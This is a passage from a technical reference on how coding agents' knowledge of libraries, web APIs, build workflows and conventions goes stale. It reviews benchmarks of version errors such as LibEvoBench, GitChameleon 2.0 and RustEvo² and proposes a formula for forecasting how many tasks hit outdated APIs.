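*VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark that upgrades dependencies with known vulnerabilities in real projects, reports much higher failure rates. When the package manager changed only the version number, 33% of patch, 42% of minor and 75% of major upgrades failed at least one check. Some upgrades may have failed because the vulnerability remained, not because the code was incompatible. An upgrade can also skip many releases, as when the Java logging library logback-classic goes from version 1.2.11 to 1.6.3. Projects that have postponed upgrades for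 years probably have failure rates closer to these than to the 7.9% for a single step.

*Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026) uses 157 Java updates that stopped a project from compiling, of which 91 (58%) were major, 63 minor and 3 patch. The dataset contains no successful updates, so it can't show what share of major updates break a project. It does show that minor updates can cause compilation failures, though usually with fewer errors (a median of two, compared with five for major updates).

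### Web services and build workflows

A project can keep using an old library for as long as it has a copy. A hosted web API runs on the provider's computers, so the provider decides when the old version stops working. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it would shut down its Assistants API on 26 August 2026. An agent with a training cutoff before the announcement could still write code for that API.

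In one study of 3,075 web APIs, covered in Chen and colleagues' review, the providers of 1,211 APIs (39%) had removed a path without first marking it as deprecated. (A path is the part of a web address that identifies a particular function or resource.) The providers of 714 APIs had changed the data type of a field in a response, 23,048 times in all. These figures are totals, not yearly rates.

Some changes to web services would look harmless in a release note but can break the programs that use them. Microsoft's Azure networking service started returning a new field, `ipTags`, before the documentation mentioned it, and programs that couldn't handle unknown fields broke. In DHIS2, a health information system, a new version required a different permission for an existing request, so a program could use the right address and parameters and still fail.

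An operator can measure how fast a service changes by saving its machine-readable specification every month, comparing the copies, and counting breaking changes per endpoint per year. This works only if the provider keeps the specification accurate, and Azure did not in the `ipTags` case. Announced shutdowns belong in a calendar, because their dates are more useful than an average rate.

Build workflows have similar problems. A workflow is a file of steps that a service such as GitHub Actions runs, typically when someone changes the code. Many steps use shared components with their own version numbers, such as `actions/checkout`, which copies a repository to the build machine. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), a study of the versions that coding agents choose, reports that agents wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release on 2 October 2026 was v7.0.1. Version 4 came out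 in September 2023, so the maintainers published three new major versions in about three years.

A workflow can still run with a component three major versions behind, but GitHub can switch off old components. On 30 January 2025, it switched off on github.com version 3 of the components that upload and download build files, and workflows that still used them began to fail. Maintainers also normally move the reference `@v4` to each new release in the 4.x series, so a step can change while the workflow file stays the same.

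### Conventions

A convention is a recommended way of doing something, and code that ignores it may still work. Three examples show how differently conventions change.

Web certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the right site, now expire sooner. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, the industry group that sets the rules, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime in steps from 398 days. It fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. A model trained before the vote might set up a yearly manual renewal. The site would work at first, then fail when the certificate expired, months after anyone had looked at the agent's work.

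In August 2024, the American standards agency NIST published its first three cryptography standards designed to withstand quantum computers. A draft plan from that November would deprecate some widely used forms of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 and disallow both methods entirely after 2035. Code that uses these methods works today, and may be acceptable for data that needs protection for only a short time. Whether an agent's choice of method is outdated therefore depends on how long the data must stay secret, which comparing software versions can't show.

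In February 2019, React, a JavaScript library for building user interfaces, began letting developers use functions for most components that had previously needed classes. Its rewritten documentation, published in March 2023, teaches functions and recommends them for new code. The newer convention is not always the better choice, because classes still work and a team with hundreds of them may reasonably want an agent to continue in the same style.

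Changes to recommended practice are hard to count because no registry lists them and they often have no version number. React's change of convention could be dated to 2019, when the new style became available, to 2023, when the documentation switched to it, or to whenever most developers adopted it. Different authorities may also give different advice at the same time. The practical solution is to list the standards and style guides that apply to a project and count the substantive revisions to each one per year. This gives a minimum for those documents. It should not be added to a count of API changes, because a revised recommendation and a removed function have very different consequences.

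### Many projects stay on old versions

All these rates describe how fast the newest software diverges from a model's training data, but many projects use older versions. Vikram and colleagues analysed packages in a 22 May 2023 snapshot of Maven that depended on the 500 most popular libraries. Of the 244,819 packages that used any of these libraries directly, 61% used an outdated version of at least one. For indirect dependencies, the share was 83%, and the median outdated version was 427 days behind.

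The study compares versions as of the dependent package's release date, so packages that their maintainers later abandoned don't inflate the result. If anything, it understates the lag, because it ignores newer major versions. A package that used the last release of version 2 counted as up to date even if version 3 had existed for years.

These figures may not apply to other languages. Java projects on Maven normally name one exact version, while npm's default is a range that accepts newer compatible releases. Rust has a similar default, and Hassnain found that 94.9% of regular dependency declarations used it. A lock file, which records the exact versions installed, can still keep such a project on old releases until someone updates the file. In Python, many of the pins that Cipollone and colleagues found for PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy are to versions several years old.

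Using old library versions carries security risks, which a later section covers, but it also reduces temporal drift. If a model's effective cutoff is 14 months ago and a project uses a library version from 18 months ago, the model's training data may cover that version well, even if the maintainers have since published eight releases. If the project moves to the newest version, all the changes in those releases become relevant at once. A model trained last month could make a different error on the old project by writing code for a newer version than the project uses.

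An operator should compare the release dates of the software versions installed in a project with the model's effective cutoff. When the agent starts a new project, adds a dependency or carries out an upgrade, the operator should use the latest release instead. For hosted services, the relevant version is the one the provider runs today.

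## What tests show about models and changing libraries

The age of a model's knowledge and how fast libraries change indicate how much the model may have missed. To measure how often it writes wrong code as a result, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Success rates on the benchmarks below range from 7% to 96%, largely because the benchmarks test different abilities.

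### How to read a benchmark of this kind

A reader should first check which tools the model had during the test. Many researchers switch off search, documentation and code execution, so the model has to answer from memory. If the model can use tools, the score measures the model and its harness together.

If the prompt names a library version, the test also measures whether the model can tell the library's releases apart. If the prompt doesn't name one, a model can do well by writing for the version most common in its training data, as long as the test uses a similar version.

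It also matters whether the APIs are older or newer than the model's cutoff. *RustEvo^2* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) used library versions chosen because most of the models had probably seen them in training, so failures on its tasks come more from outdated knowledge or mixing up versions than from missing knowledge.

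Scores also depend on how the researchers check the answers. Comparing names is practical for 100,000 tasks, but it counts a working alternative as wrong. Running the code avoids this, although a weak test can still pass code that fails silently.

| Benchmark | What the model gets | Age of the APIs | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | the start of a real function | mixed | name of the function called |
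| LibEvoBench (Cipollone and colleagues) | code, a description or a name, usually with a version | older than the cutoff for the newest models, mixed for others | names of functions and parameters |
| GitChameleon 2.0 (Misra and colleagues) | a task and a version | older than most models' cutoffs | runs the code against hidden tests |
| RustEvo² (Liang and colleagues) | a task, with or without facts about the API | 204 tasks older than the cutoffs, 220 newer | runs the code against tests |

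### Early results on deprecated functions

In 2024, Wang and colleagues published what they call the first study of deprecated APIs in code completion. They took 28,125 real Python functions, cut each one off just before a call to a deprecated API or its replacement, and had seven models, from the very small CodeGen-350M to GPT-3.5, write the next line. Depending on the model, 9% to 23% of the lines called either API, and 25% to 37% of those calls used the deprecated one.

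The second range does not apply to all the generated code. For CodeLlama-7b, 34% of 23% comes to 8% of completions.

The models tended to follow the surrounding code. They chose the deprecated API in 70% to 90% of these calls if the original function had used it, compared with 9% to 18% if the function had used the replacement. The rate of deprecated calls also varied by library, from under 20% for NumPy to between 50% and 70% for PyTorch. All seven models are long obsolete, so these figures don't show how often current models make the mistake.

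### How LibEvoBench works

Cipollone and colleagues built LibEvoBench from ten versions each of PyTorch and NumPy and nine of SciPy. It contains about 125,000 test items in three tasks.

- In *API calling*, the model sees part of a real source file from GitHub with one library call missing, and fills in the call. The project pins an exact version of the library, so there is no doubt about which version applies.
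- In *API identification*, the model gets a module, a version and a description from which a program has removed the function's name. It has to supply the name. For the inverse fast Hankel transform in SciPy 1.7's `scipy.fft` module, for example, the answer is `ifht`.
- In *signature recall*, the model gets a function's name and a version, and writes out the parameters from memory.

API calling comes in four forms. In the first three, the model gets the code alone, the code with a redacted description, or the code with a redacted description and the version. In the fourth, it gets the function's name and the version, and its score depends on the arguments it writes.

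The score for choosing a function is the share of exact matches. The score for signature recall is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the parameters listed by the model that are right) and recall (the share of the function's actual parameters that the model lists). If a function has four parameters and the model lists two of them plus an invented one, precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 4/7, or about 57%.

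The main comparison is between stable and evolving APIs, because both come from the same library versions and the prompts have the same form. Cipollone and colleagues had already recorded which functions and parameters exist in which version, so a program can classify every answer by checking it against that record.

| Category | Functions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the intended function | belongs to the function in this version |
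| Invalid | exists in this version but is not the intended function | (not used) |
| Anachronistic | exists only in other versions | belonged to the function only in other versions |
| Unknown | exists in none of the versions studied | never belonged to the function in those versions |

By this scheme, `torch.lstsq` would be an anachronistic answer for a project on PyTorch 2.3.

Such answers were rare at the function level, at about 1% or less for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When these models chose the wrong function, they usually chose another that exists in the requested version. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that models fall back on common functions that work in most versions, which hides how little they know about any particular version.

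Anachronistic errors are more common among parameters. When GPT-5.4 recalled the signatures of PyTorch functions whose parameters had changed, 86.8% of the parameters it listed were correct, 6.4% belonged to another version and 6.8% were unknown, so nearly half of its errors came from the wrong version. When it only had to fill in the arguments of a call in real code, the anachronistic share was 1.4%. A call can omit optional arguments, and models seem to write only the ones they are confident about.

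### Scores on stable and evolving APIs

Every model that Cipollone and colleagues tested did worse on evolving APIs. The table shows six of the thirteen.

| Model | Stable | Evolving | Gap | Overall score (SEUS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
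| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |

SEUS stands for Software Evolution Understanding Score. If S is the score on stable APIs and E the score on evolving ones, then for each library and task it is

the average over versions of 2SE/(S + E), minus half the standard deviation of E across versions, minus half the rate of anachronistic errors.

The final score starts with the harmonic mean of these results, 2SE/(S + E), which keeps a model from making up for poor results on evolving APIs with good ones on stable APIs. For GPT-5.4 the mean is about 89.1, and subtracting the two penalties of 2.0 and 1.0 points gives roughly the 86.0 in the table. GPT-5.5 ranks second mainly because its results vary more from version to version. The 0.9-point difference between the two models is no reason to prefer either.

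The gap depends heavily on the task, as the results for GPT-5.5 show. Each cell gives the stable score first.

| Task | PyTorch | NumPy | SciPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| API calling, with a description | 90.4 / 89.0 | 88.0 / 83.6 | 95.4 / 90.1 |
| API identification | 92.3 / 84.3 | 92.2 / 87.2 | 89.3 / 87.7 |
| Signature recall | 95.7 / 86.1 | 92.5 / 88.4 | 99.0 / 80.1 |

The 1.4-point difference in real PyTorch code is within the margin of error. The largest gap, almost 19 points, is in recalling SciPy signatures, which programmers and agents seldom have to do in full. The average gap of 6 points may therefore overstate how much more often GPT-5.5 would make mistakes with an evolving API in ordinary work. However, the API-calling scores in the table cover only the function's name, and an agent also has to get the arguments right.

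Projects also seem to call evolving APIs less often than one would expect from their number. Most of PyTorch's APIs are evolving, but in the API-calling task, whose APIs come from real projects, stable APIs outnumbered evolving ones by almost six to one.

PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy are all scientific libraries. Cipollone and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with Django, Transformers and aiohttp, which serve other purposes, and found the same pattern.

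### Naming the version makes little difference

Adding a redacted description to the code raised scores by 10 to 20 points. Also adding the library version produced no consistent gain. On evolving PyTorch APIs, it changed GPT-5.1's score by +1.2 points, Gemini 3 Flash's by +1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by −0.1. Writing "use PyTorch 2.2" in an agent's instructions may therefore not be enough to prevent version errors.

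The description indicates which function the programmer wants, but usually not what changed between versions. The gain from the description is therefore weak evidence about whether current documentation corrects outdated knowledge, a question covered in a later section.

These models answered without reasoning, the intermediate steps that many models can write before they answer. When Cipollone and colleagues turned reasoning on for the same three models, scores rose, and naming the version now added 2.5, 2.8 and 1.7 points. The gap between stable and evolving APIs was slightly smaller than without reasoning, but it still grew from the oldest PyTorch version to the newest.

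| Model | Gap without reasoning, oldest → newest | Gap with reasoning, oldest → newest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 → 24.8 | 5.2 → 21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 → 20.2 | 5.5 → 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 → 11.5 | 4.7 → 10.9 |

Reasoning can help a model work out what a function probably does, but it can't recover a parameter name the model never learned.

### Why scores fall on recent versions

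The training cutoff is the obvious explanation for the widening gap, since a model's training data can't cover versions released later. Cipollone and colleagues tested this in an appendix by grouping the 29 versions into ten-month periods, counted from each model's declared cutoff. They left out the Qwen models because their developer had not published a cutoff.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have a declared cutoff of August 2025, and GPT-5.5 has one of December 2025. Every version in the benchmark was released before these cutoffs, but all three models still did worse on evolving APIs, and the gap grew as the versions got newer. For models whose cutoffs fell within the range of release dates, scores on evolving APIs dropped by 4.8 points over the periods before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the decline depends on how much code had used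 a version by the time of training, rather than on whether the version was released before or after the cutoff.

The first result is good evidence that the cutoff is not the whole explanation, but the conclusion goes too far because the larger drop came after the cutoff. Cipollone and colleagues also argue that if nearness to the cutoff were responsible, scores on stable APIs would fall too. Those scores could hold steady anyway, because a stable API is the same in every version, so a model can answer correctly about a new release from what it learned about an old one.

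The analysis uses declared cutoffs, but a model's effective cutoff for library code could be much earlier, so some of the recent versions might be missing from its knowledge after all. That would not explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already 5.6 points worse on evolving APIs in the oldest PyTorch version.

A plausible cause is that training data contains little text about recent releases, as the section on knowledge age explained. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, *LibEvolutionEval*, also found lower accuracy on recent versions with little training coverage. And the three sizes of Qwen3.5, which share training data, declined almost in parallel. None of this directly measures how much text about recent releases the training data contains, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of closed models.

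The APIs themselves may also differ. The evolving APIs in a new version include recent additions, which in a mature library are often specialised functions that few people may ever write about. Signatures also tend to grow as maintainers add options, which makes them harder to recall in full. Testing later models on the same versions would help separate these causes. If time is the main factor, the gap on a given version should shrink with each new generation of models. GPT-5.5's average gap is about half that of GPT-5.1 (6.2 points against 12.2), but it is also a better model overall.

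A model can know little about changes released just before its cutoff, as an example from Liang and colleagues shows. Rust 1.77, released in March 2024, made the method `slice::first_chunk_mut` available for general use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a cutoff in April 2024, still wrote an older and less safe pattern for the same job. The model used the new method correctly when the prompt mentioned it.

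Models can also struggle with old library versions. Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, ran models' solutions to 316 Python tasks in two environments, one with older library versions and one with newer ones. Without version information, Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on its first attempt in 32% of tasks in the older environment and 41% in the newer one. GPT-OSS-120B scored 27% and 37%. Some of the tasks may be harder with old versions, because other researchers wrote the benchmark without this comparison in mind. Naming the library and its version helped in five of six comparisons, by at most 3.8 points, which is slightly more encouraging than the LibEvoBench result.

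A model therefore probably knows a library best in the versions that appear most in its training data, knows much older and very recent versions less well, and can only guess about versions released after its cutoff. An operator should treat a release from the last few months before the cutoff with almost as much caution as one from after it.

### Running code against a stated version

GitChameleon 2.0 has only 328 problems, but Misra and colleagues wrote them by hand. Each problem is about a documented breaking change in one of 26 Python libraries. The library versions were released between 2014 and 2023, most of them in 2021 or later. Each prompt states the version to use, and hidden tests run every solution with exactly that version installed.

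The large commercial models in the original comparison, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, solved 48% to 51% of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash, which Misra and colleagues added later, reached 55.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 43.6%. The standard error is about 2.8 points, so the differences among the original commercial models are too small to rank them reliably.

These scores are much lower than those in LibEvoBench because most of the models are older, every problem targets a breaking change, and a solution has to work as a whole. Most code doesn't involve a breaking change, so the scores don't imply that half of an agent's ordinary code would fail.

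Some failures may not be crashes, because a test can reject a solution for using an outdated parameter even if the code would run. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini passed the parameter `bw` to a plotting function in seaborn 0.13.0, and the test rejected this with a message that `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` should replace `bw`.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised o3-mini's score from 45.1% to 50.9% but lowered o1's from 51.2% to 41.2%. This fits the LibEvoBench finding that reasoning doesn't reliably make up for missing knowledge of library versions.

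### APIs from before and after the cutoff

Liang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of APIs from before and after a training cutoff. They collected 588 changes to Rust's standard libraries and 15 popular packages, and had DeepSeek-V3 write a programming task and tests for each change. The comparison used 204 tasks based on Rust versions from July to October 2023 and 220 based on versions from September 2024 to January 2025. The five models tested had cutoffs between October 2023 and July 2024.

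| | Earlier APIs | Later APIs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without information about the API | 56.1% | 32.5% | 23.6 points |
| With information about the API | 70.9% | 41.4% | 29.5 points |

The averages match the results for the individual models, all of which did worse on the later APIs, by 18.5 to 31.3 points.

The second row makes the first harder to interpret. If lack of knowledge were the only problem, supplying the information should have narrowed the gap, but it widened. Liang and colleagues suggest that models make better use of information about APIs they already know. The later tasks may also be harder, since the two sets contain different tasks. In that case, 23.6 points overstates the effect of the cutoff. A current model's cutoff is later than both sets, so if one were tested on the same 424 tasks, any remaining gap would mostly reflect difficulty.

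The 32.5% result shows that models can solve a fair number of tasks about APIs they have never seen, perhaps by guessing from names or from similar functions. If an agent gets a third of the tasks right in a test on a new library, its operator therefore has little evidence that the model knows the library.

In a separate test, Liang and colleagues gave ten models information about 50 stable and 50 changed APIs. The models solved 72.2% of the tasks with stable APIs and 54.6% of those with changed APIs, so the gap is not limited to Python.

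The hardest type of change differed between the two benchmarks. In the Rust benchmark, with information supplied, models solved 65.8% of tasks on newly available APIs and 38.0% of tasks on changes in behaviour. In GitChameleon 2.0, new features were the hardest, at 25% to 50%, and changes in behaviour the easiest, at 55% to 65%. However, GitChameleon has few problems on changes in behaviour, and models had to recall its new features unaided. It is too early to rank types of change by difficulty in general.

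### Results for newer models

The newest model in LibEvoBench is GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Most results for later models come from smaller tests by library maintainers and individual developers, each covering one product.

Schmid and McDonald gave Gemini models 117 prompts for code that uses Google's SDKs and counted an answer as a failure if it used an old SDK. Without help, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash each passed 6.8% of the prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. Gemini 3.5 Flash now passes more than 70%, according to Conffab's summary of a talk. The speaker credited a later cutoff and supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. But the model's declared cutoff is the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so most of the improvement probably came from the fine-tuning. Google has a strong reason to teach its models about its own SDK, but the maintainers of a small library can't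 count on any model developer to do the same for them.

The forum post *Ever had Cursor confidently write a deprecated API?* gives results for Claude Opus 4.8 on three JavaScript and TypeScript packages with recent major releases. The model scored 90 out of 100 for both Zod 4 and Vercel's AI SDK 7, and 80 for Prisma 7, where it still wrote setup code that Prisma had removed. With about 15 tasks per package, the standard error is around 10 points, so the difference between 90 and 80 could be chance. The test also checks only that the code compiles, so it would miss changes in behaviour.

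The maintainers of the web framework Next.js publish two success rates for each agent they test. In September 2026, the lower rate was 96% for Claude Opus 5 in the harness Claude Code, and 79% for both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, the lower rate for Muse Spark Open was 93%. These agents do far better than the models tested in GitChameleon 2.0, but better knowledge can't explain all of the improvement, because the tasks are different and the agents have tools.

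### Do tests without tools understate agents?

A coding agent can normally run its code, read the installed package and search the web, but LibEvoBench's main tests allow none of this. Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent looks things up only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch completions, with reasoning switched on and the PyTorch version in every prompt, but it never searched. It had got about a fifth of similar completions wrong without the tool, so searching could probably have prevented many errors. The result is less conclusive than it looks because the system prompt told the model to output only the missing code. An agent working through a long task with ordinary instructions might search more.

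Misra and colleagues provide better evidence that tools help. When models could see the result of one test and try again, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on the hidden tests rose from 48.8% to 65.9%, and GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 44.2% to 68.0%. Claude failed about a third less often, and GPT-4.1-mini 43% less often. In a separate trial of agents with web search, letting them run code as well raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 41.7% to 55.3%.

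Search alone was less useful. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems without tools but only 23.9% as an agent with a search engine and no way to run code. The agent software may explain part of the drop, but the result shows that access to current information doesn't guarantee better code.

The gains from running code also depend on the test. For every model, the gap between results on the visible test and the hidden tests widened after the model revised its code, so some revisions satisfied only the visible test. The researchers had also written the visible test with the breaking change in mind. An ordinary project may have no test that covers the change, in which case running the code will not reveal a silent failure.

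Ruby on Rails (2026) reports how current agents found suitable functions in the Rails web framework, over 63 runs per model.

| Model | Recalled unprompted | Found in output | Passed over | Wrote its own version | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26 | 9 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21 | 6 | 21 | 12 | 3 |

All three models recalled the function from memory more often than they found it in tool output, and in more than 40% of runs the agent skipped the function or wrote a substitute. Those runs didn't necessarily fail, since a substitute can work. A later cutoff doesn't fully explain Fable 5.1's better recall, because it mentioned `quote_column_name` unprompted, which no earlier model had done, and that function is nearly as old as Rails' database library.

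## Estimating how soon an agent's knowledge goes stale

To roughly forecast how many of a project's tasks will run into outdated knowledge in six months or a year, an operator needs three inputs: the age of the model's knowledge, how fast the relevant APIs change, and how many of those APIs a typical task uses. A benchmark can't provide this forecast. The formula below is this reference's own model. Nobody has tested it against real agents, so it is better for comparing projects and choosing a review date than for predicting exact failure rates.

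### The formula

An *item* is anything in the agent's output that a new release can make wrong, such as a function call, an option or a version tag. Suppose that item i changes incompatibly at a constant rate of rᵢ per year. The chance that it has not changed after a years is then exp(−rᵢa), so for a model with knowledge age a, the chance that the item is outdated is

1 − exp(−rᵢa).

A task contains no outdated items only if every item it uses has stayed the same. If items change independently, the chances of staying the same multiply, and the exponents add up. With R as the sum of the rates of all the items in the task, the chance that at least one of them is outdated is

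1 − exp(−aR).

If a share f of the items changed over T years, the matching rate is r = −ln(1 − f)/T.

For example, if a task uses 20 items that each change at a rate of 3% a year, R is 0.6. The formula then gives 26% of such tasks at least one outdated item after six months, 45% after one year and 70% after two. The share reaches half after ln 2/0.6 = 1.16 years, or about 14 months. The risk for the whole task is much higher than 3% a year because any of the 20 items could be outdated.

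Compilers, tests and reviewers will catch many of these errors. If they catch each incompatible change with probability c, the rate of uncaught changes is (1 − c)R. If c is 0.9, about 5.8% of tasks one year after the cutoff contain an uncaught outdated item.

The estimate also depends on what the operator counts as a change. Of the 830 deprecated Python APIs that He and Xiao followed, 77 still had both the old call and its original definition in place in August 2025. An operator can therefore use a count of deprecation notices to forecast how often an agent will write outdated code, but needs a count of removals to forecast how often it will write broken code.

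### A slower and a faster library

This choice greatly changes the counts for NumPy and PyTorch. He and Xiao found 23 deprecated APIs with a named replacement in NumPy and 52 in PyTorch. Cipollone and colleagues counted every API whose parameters changed at least once, and found 407 of 2,566 in NumPy and 1,184 of 5,178 in PyTorch.

Neither study gives a yearly rate, so the table relies on assumptions. The deprecations are spread over about 14 years of NumPy releases and eight years of PyTorch releases, then divided by the API totals from Cipollone and colleagues. Their parameter changes are assumed to have taken place over four years, and each task is assumed to use 20 items of average stability.

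| Library | What counts as a change | Rate per item per year | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | deprecation with a named replacement | 0.06% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| PyTorch | deprecation with a named replacement | 0.13% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| NumPy | any change of parameters | 4.3% | 35% | 58% | 82% |
| PyTorch | any change of parameters | 6.5% | 48% | 73% | 93% |

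PyTorch changes 1.5 to 2 times as fast as NumPy by either count, but the high count gives rates at least 50 times those of the low count. The low count leaves out changed defaults, changes in behaviour and anything removed without a named replacement. The high count includes new optional parameters, which normally don't break existing calls. The true rate of incompatible change is probably between the two, but published figures don't show where.

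For ordinary code, the figure is probably well below the high count, because maintainers seem to break the popular parts of a library less often. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Refactoring Activities* (2017) compared used and unused classes in eight Java libraries, and found incompatible changes more often in the classes that no other project used. A few changes can still reach many people. In the Go study cited earlier, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem*, client programs used only 3.1% of the things that broke, yet these changes may have affected a third of the programs.

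The HTTP library requests falls outside the range of these two libraries, with only one such deprecation in more than ten years of releases. At that rate, even a task that used every function in the library would have an R of at most 0.1, so at most 10% of such tasks would contain an outdated item after a year.

Frameworks for building AI agents are at the other extreme. *SelfHeal* (2026), a study of bugs in such agents, reports more than 55 new versions of the framework LangChain in 2024 and more than 45 in 2025. According to *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025), LangChain upgrades frequently break its API. Neither study measures how many releases would break a typical task. If one release in 50 did, 45 releases a year would give an R of 0.9, and half of the tasks would have an outdated item after about nine months. If one in ten did, reaching that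 point would take only eight weeks.

### Which input matters most

The formula uses only the product of age and rate, so doubling either has the same effect, but operators usually know the age much more accurately than the rate. For GPT-OSS-120B, the declared and effective cutoffs gave knowledge ages of 29 and 39 months, which differ by a factor of about 1.3, while the rates in the table differ by a factor of 50 for a single library. Operators can easily estimate the number of items in a task from a sample of the agent's recent changes.

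An operator with limited time should therefore start with the rate, and measure it for the items the agent uses most often rather than for whole libraries. The operator can list perhaps 50 common calls and options, go through two or three years of release notes, and count the changes that would have made existing code fail or return something different. An item with no recorded changes may still have a true rate above zero. Pooling similar items gives a steadier estimate. For example, three changes among 50 items over three years, or 150 item-years, would give a rate of 2% a year.

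If tests show different effective cutoffs for different libraries, each item should have its own age aᵢ, and the sum of rᵢaᵢ replaces aR.

The expected number of uncaught changes in a task is (1 − c)aR, so checks matter as much as age. Raising the share of changes caught from 90% to 95% halves this number, as would using a model whose knowledge is half as old. However, the catch rate is hard to know, and an average can hide a type of change that the checks often miss. Suppose that in the 20-item example, 80% of changes produce errors, and the checks catch 95% of these. The other 20% are silent, and the checks catch only 30% of them. The share of tasks with an uncaught outdated item at one year is then about 10%, not 5.8%. More than three-quarters of the uncaught changes are silent, so catching more of the visible errors would achieve little.

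### Changes that arrive together

The formula assumes that items change independently, but maintainers often save up changes for a major release, and even a single edit can contain hundreds of changes. *Roseau* (2025), a paper about a tool that finds breaking changes in Java code, describes a February 2016 edit to Google's Guava library that removed 270 methods from one class.

If a library changes only in a major release every two years, and each release changes 6% of its items, the average is still 3% a year. Each release would affect 1 − 0.94²⁰, or 71%, of tasks with 20 items. When a model's knowledge is one year old, there is a 50% chance that a release has come out since, so across many such projects about 35% of tasks would contain an outdated item, compared with the formula's 45%. But in any one project, the share would be zero before the release and 71% afterwards.

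Items can also depend on each other within a task. If all 20 belong to one feature and always change together, only 3% of tasks contain an outdated item after a year, but those tasks may need a complete rewrite. For example, according to the study of agent frameworks, upgrading AutoGen from version 0.2 to 0.4 was difficult because the format for defining tools had changed. Such a change would affect every tool definition in a program at once.

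Clustering therefore makes the formula overstate how many tasks contain an outdated item and understate how badly those tasks are affected. It also makes the release calendar more informative than the average rate. An operator who knows that a major version is due in March should plan a review for March, regardless of the formula's estimate.

Differences between tasks have a similar but smaller effect. If half of the tasks have an R of 0.2 and half have an R of 1.0, the average R is 0.6, but 41% of tasks contain an outdated item after a year, compared with 45% if every task had an R of 0.6.

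### Errors on the first day

With an age of zero, the formula predicts no outdated items. Real models do make version errors about releases from before their cutoff. The simplest correction is a starting error rate b, measured on tasks about older releases, which changes the forecast to

1 − (1 − b) exp(−aR).

If 10% of tasks contain a version error at the start, the 20-item example rises from 45% to 51% at one year.

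Version numbers need a larger correction. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* compared the library versions that ten models wrote into their code with the models' cutoffs. The median version was 9 to 31 months older than the cutoff, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4 the gap was about 16 months, and two Qwen3 models with the same cutoff had gaps of 19 and 21 months.

For version tags, an operator can add this gap to the age. With a 16-month gap, the share in the 20-item example would be 55% on the cutoff date and 75% a year later. Using the same gap for function calls would probably overestimate staleness, because a model can write an old version number and still use the newer functions correctly.

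### Rates that change over time

Libraries often make fewer breaking changes as they mature. *Roseau* traces Guava through 6,839 commits (saved sets of edits) over 14 years and finds that most of the breaking changes came early, with very few after 2018. The analysis took 13 minutes, so measuring a library's history no longer requires much computing time. Counting by commit can overstate the number of breaking changes, though, because maintainers may add something and remove it before the next release, so users never receive it. Comparing published releases avoids this.

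For a mature library, R averaged over its whole history will usually be too high. If R averaged 0.6 over ten years but 0.2 over the last two, the ten-year average gives 45% at one year and the two-year average gives 18%. The recent rate would be too low for a library whose maintainers are planning a redesign.

Part of this problem disappears when an operator remembers that most of the period in question has already happened. Nobody has to forecast the changes between the effective cutoff and today, because the release notes list them. If N is the average number of these changes that touch a task, and t is the time from now in years, the forecast becomes

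1 − exp(−(N + Rt)).

If a model's knowledge is ten months old and a project's tasks each run into 0.1 known changes on average, about 10% of tasks run into at least one change today. With a future R of 0.6 changes per task per year, that share rises to 33% in six months. Without the count of known changes, the formula would have given 39% today.

### Projects on old versions

If the installed version of a library was released before the effective cutoff, the age in the formula should be zero for that library until the project upgrades.

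The model may still write for a newer version than the project uses. The estimate then depends on the gap, in either direction, between the version the model tends to write for and the version installed. Suppose a model tends to write for releases from 16 months before its cutoff. A project on a release from 18 months before the cutoff is two months away, and R = 0.6 gives about 10%. A project on a release from five years before the cutoff is 44 months away, and the same formula gives 89%. The 89% is pessimistic, since models also learn old versions and often copy the style of the surrounding code.

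### How published studies measure ageing

The closest published counterpart to this forecast covers much simpler models. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied models that predict numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature, a flight delay, a patient's waiting time or a share price. They define a model's age as the time since it was last trained on then-current data.

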